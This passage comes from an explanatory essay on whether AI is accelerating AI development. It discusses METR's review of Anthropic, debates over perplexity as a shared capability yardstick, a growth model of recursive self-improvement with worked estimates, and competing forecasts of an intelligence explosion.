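METR disclosed some other reasons for caution. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

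Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its thresholds.

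Not wanting to give competitors a roadmap is a reasonable argument for redacting details of training methods. It is a weaker argument for redacting a summary number, such as the trend in algorithmic efficiency, because competitors might learn from such a number that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it. Outsiders who haven't seen the redacted text can't tell how much of it was method details and how much was summary numbers.

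### Which yardstick to use

Companies need a common measure of pace to agree on one. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

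Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next tokens of a text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability given to each correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better predictor scores lower. The measure needs no graders, and it doesn't run out of questions as a benchmark does. A fair comparison would require every company to use the same text, unseen in training, and to correct for the different ways in which models divide text into tokens.

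METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had already pointed out the main weakness of the proposed measure, which is that perplexity doesn't capture improvements made after a model's initial training on text, including those behind reasoning models. It instead defined progress through a hypothetical panel of experts, who would use benchmarks and other evidence to judge the economic value of different models. Such a panel could take account of more than perplexity does, but its verdicts would depend on judgment and be slow to produce.

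Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to score badly, and a model can be mediocre at predicting ordinary text but excellent at programming. The limit would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

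Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. This fits METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also means outsiders can't track the pace of progress by counting chips.

For now, each company decides what to measure and how much of it to publish. The research organization RAND found that no systematic reporting exists on how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable public figure for Anthropic's competitors.

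## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its models about twice as fast as before. How that pace changes next depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better models can speed up research further, but researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work.

### A growth model

Economists study this question with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing. Let R be research effort, which includes people, AI agents and computing for experiments. In its simplest form, the model is

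growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below 1 if, for example, researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as A rises.

For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns parameter, r.

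Suppose that AI does all the research and that effort is proportional to A. Each doubling of A then doubles the effort, which is enough to support r further doublings at the old pace. If r is above 1, growth accelerates. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Growth can therefore accelerate even as ideas become harder to find, as long as effort grows fast enough to compensate.

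Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

| | Accelerating case | Fading case |
|---|---|---|
| λ and β | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| r | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 22.6 years |
| Time for all ten doublings | 5.8 years | 75 years |

The third row comes from substituting A for R, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). When λ exceeds β by 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes 1/1.15 = 0.87 times as long. When λ is 0.5 less than β, each doubling takes 2^0.5 = 1.41 times as long as the one before.

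Taken literally, the accelerating case fits infinitely many doublings into less than eight years, which is impossible because software can't become infinitely efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that returns worsen as software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that the time each feedback cycle takes is pivotal. For instance, if training and testing each new model takes at least a month, at most twelve generations fit into a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity.

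### Limited computing and partial automation

The accelerating case assumes that research effort keeps up with A, but agents need chips to run their experiments. Suppose effort depends equally on AI labor and on computing for experiments:

R = √(AI labor × computing)

If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling A raises effort by only 41%. The exponent on A falls from 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 to 0.35 − 0.5 = −0.15, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. Growth therefore slows instead of accelerating, although r is still 1.4. If research needed labor and experiments in fixed proportions, extra agents would add nothing once all the chips were in use.

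Nobody knows which of these formulas is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive 2025 attempt to estimate how well labor can replace experiments. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Experiments are therefore a large input, but their share of computing doesn't show how much more a better researcher could learn from each one.

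Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. In one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the efficiency of models' initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If training runs stopped growing, some of these gains might stop too. Revenue from more capable AI can pay for more chips, which creates another, slower feedback loop.

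While automation is partial, people also limit how fast research can go. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. At 99%, it would be at most 100 times as fast. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones, so data from today's laboratories may understate how strong the feedback will become.

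According to Todd, Anthropic estimated that even if its researchers were four times as productive, overall progress would be less than twice as fast. Full automation would remove the limit that human researchers impose, but computing would still be limited and ideas would still get harder to find, so it doesn't guarantee the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

### Estimates of the loop's strength

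Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the public index on which Anthropic based its own. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities, and the feedback sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

- **The return to research** is r, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, so r is about 1.
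- **The effect of efficiency on capability** is about 6.5 ECI points each time efficiency rises by a factor of e (2.72). A doubling adds 4.5 points.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much each ECI point adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence for this.

With the first two values, the product reaches 1 if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Even if AI had multiplied all research effort by four over those 16 points, each point would have added only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

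In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely, which is one reason for caution. The threefold figure dates from 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold.

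The choice is enough to change the conclusion. Applying the paper's formula to the same 16 points, and still assuming that research effort triples each year, gives these strengths, where 1 is the threshold:

| Effect of AI on research effort | Efficiency grows 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 1.3 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Multiplied by 1.67 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
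| Multiplied by 4 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because staff tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labor is only part of research effort. Effort may also be growing more than threefold, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If all of AI's effect on research came in the last five points, the current strengths would be about three times those in the table. The middle row would then exceed 1 at sixfold progress.

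### The case that the loop is far too weak

In September 2026, the futurist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, if efficiency triples each year, that strength means AI multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. A gap as large as Naam's requires AI to have had a small effect on research, and it shrinks if algorithms are improving more than threefold a year.

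Naam's evidence for a small effect comes largely from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ. An agent that needs one correction can also save a researcher a lot of time, so the figures are better evidence of how far away full automation is than of how much AI helps now.

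Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. This is consistent with computing power limiting how many experiments researchers can run, but they may also have chosen better experiments, which a count would miss.

The same essay questions whether adding agents can make up for limited ability. Naam cites one forecasting model in which doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries, and another in which it speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.6. Naam reads the experiments as showing that adding agents brings at best logarithmic returns on hard problems, so a million agents would contribute only twice as much as a thousand. Since each doubling of efficiency needs a fixed percentage more research, returns that weak could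 not sustain the feedback loop.

Returns on AI research as a whole may not be logarithmic, even if returns on a single hard problem are, because much of the research consists of separate improvements to data, training code and chips. Naam accepts that the output of independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents. The total gain then depends on computing power and on how many good projects remain.

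METR's November report on Anthropic doesn't clearly contradict Naam. Its central estimates imply that AI's added help has multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.67. If research effort rose by the same factor over the 16 points, the loop's strength would be 0.21, about five times too weak to sustain itself. But METR thought hiring and other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI explained most of it a year later. This suggests AI's effect rose quickly during 2026, so the loop's current strength may be well above the average.

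The report also can't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without more staff and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold and finds that rapid progress can occur below it. A system can also cross the threshold before any acceleration becomes visible. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who think that spending on computing drives Anthropic's progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not determine how much of the acceleration came from more computing for experiments and agents.

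### Whether discoveries have sped up

If AI were already making research much more productive, public records of discoveries might show it. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for changes in the pace of discovery from January 2026 onward.

The clearest change was in computer security. The data-transfer program cURL had 9 reported vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, while OpenSSL, an encryption library, went from 6 to 39 by early August. Reports of vulnerabilities that attackers actually exploited grew much more slowly. In mathematics, METR found that progress had probably accelerated, but the change was hard to measure. The evidence has since become much stronger, because OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

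Optimization, the category closest to improving AI, showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven long-running records, including two contests to train models as fast as possible. In one, nanoGPT, the training time for a small language model has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. AI systems made five of the recorded improvements, but these accounted for a fairly small share of the total.

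The result is evidence against a large general speedup in optimization, but only weak evidence against one inside AI companies. These companies have reasons to keep their best methods secret, and METR notes that Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. Outsiders may also spend much less on these contests than companies spend on their own training code.

METR cites an example in which AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster but cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%. Cunningham and colleagues expect such gains to come in spurts. AI may quickly improve the parts of training that are easy to test, then have little left to gain until it can improve the other parts.

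### What the forecasts turn on

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers count effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which favors acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also count computing for experiments. If efficiency triples while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, but if effort also triples once computing is included, r is 1. Companies could narrow this disagreement by publishing what they spend on staff, experiments and AI agents, along with the computing they use to train each model.

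Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, 2026, he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Patel argues that in AI research, as in mathematics, models can practice thousands of times on problems with answers that can be checked.

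*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the argument that an automated researcher would work about ten times as fast as a person, day and night, and so do about 50 times as much each week. The comparison with mathematics is weaker here because testing a training method may take thousands of chips, far more computing than checking a proof. Patel's forecast therefore depends on how much useful research the extra work produces when computing is limited. OpenAI's 1.6-fold rise in experiments is one early sign that the gain may be far smaller than 50-fold, though its agents were not yet working on their own.

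In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Erdil and others on how a shortage of high-quality data could limit AI capabilities. If it does, models could keep improving at easily graded tasks, including parts of AI research, without improving as much at other work.

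A long forecast like Erdil's therefore depends on how well gains on graded tasks carry over to work without a clear score. Anthropic's capability index can't show this, since it measures mostly well-specified tasks. The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 was still much weaker at work without a clear score, but newer models have not been tested in the same way.
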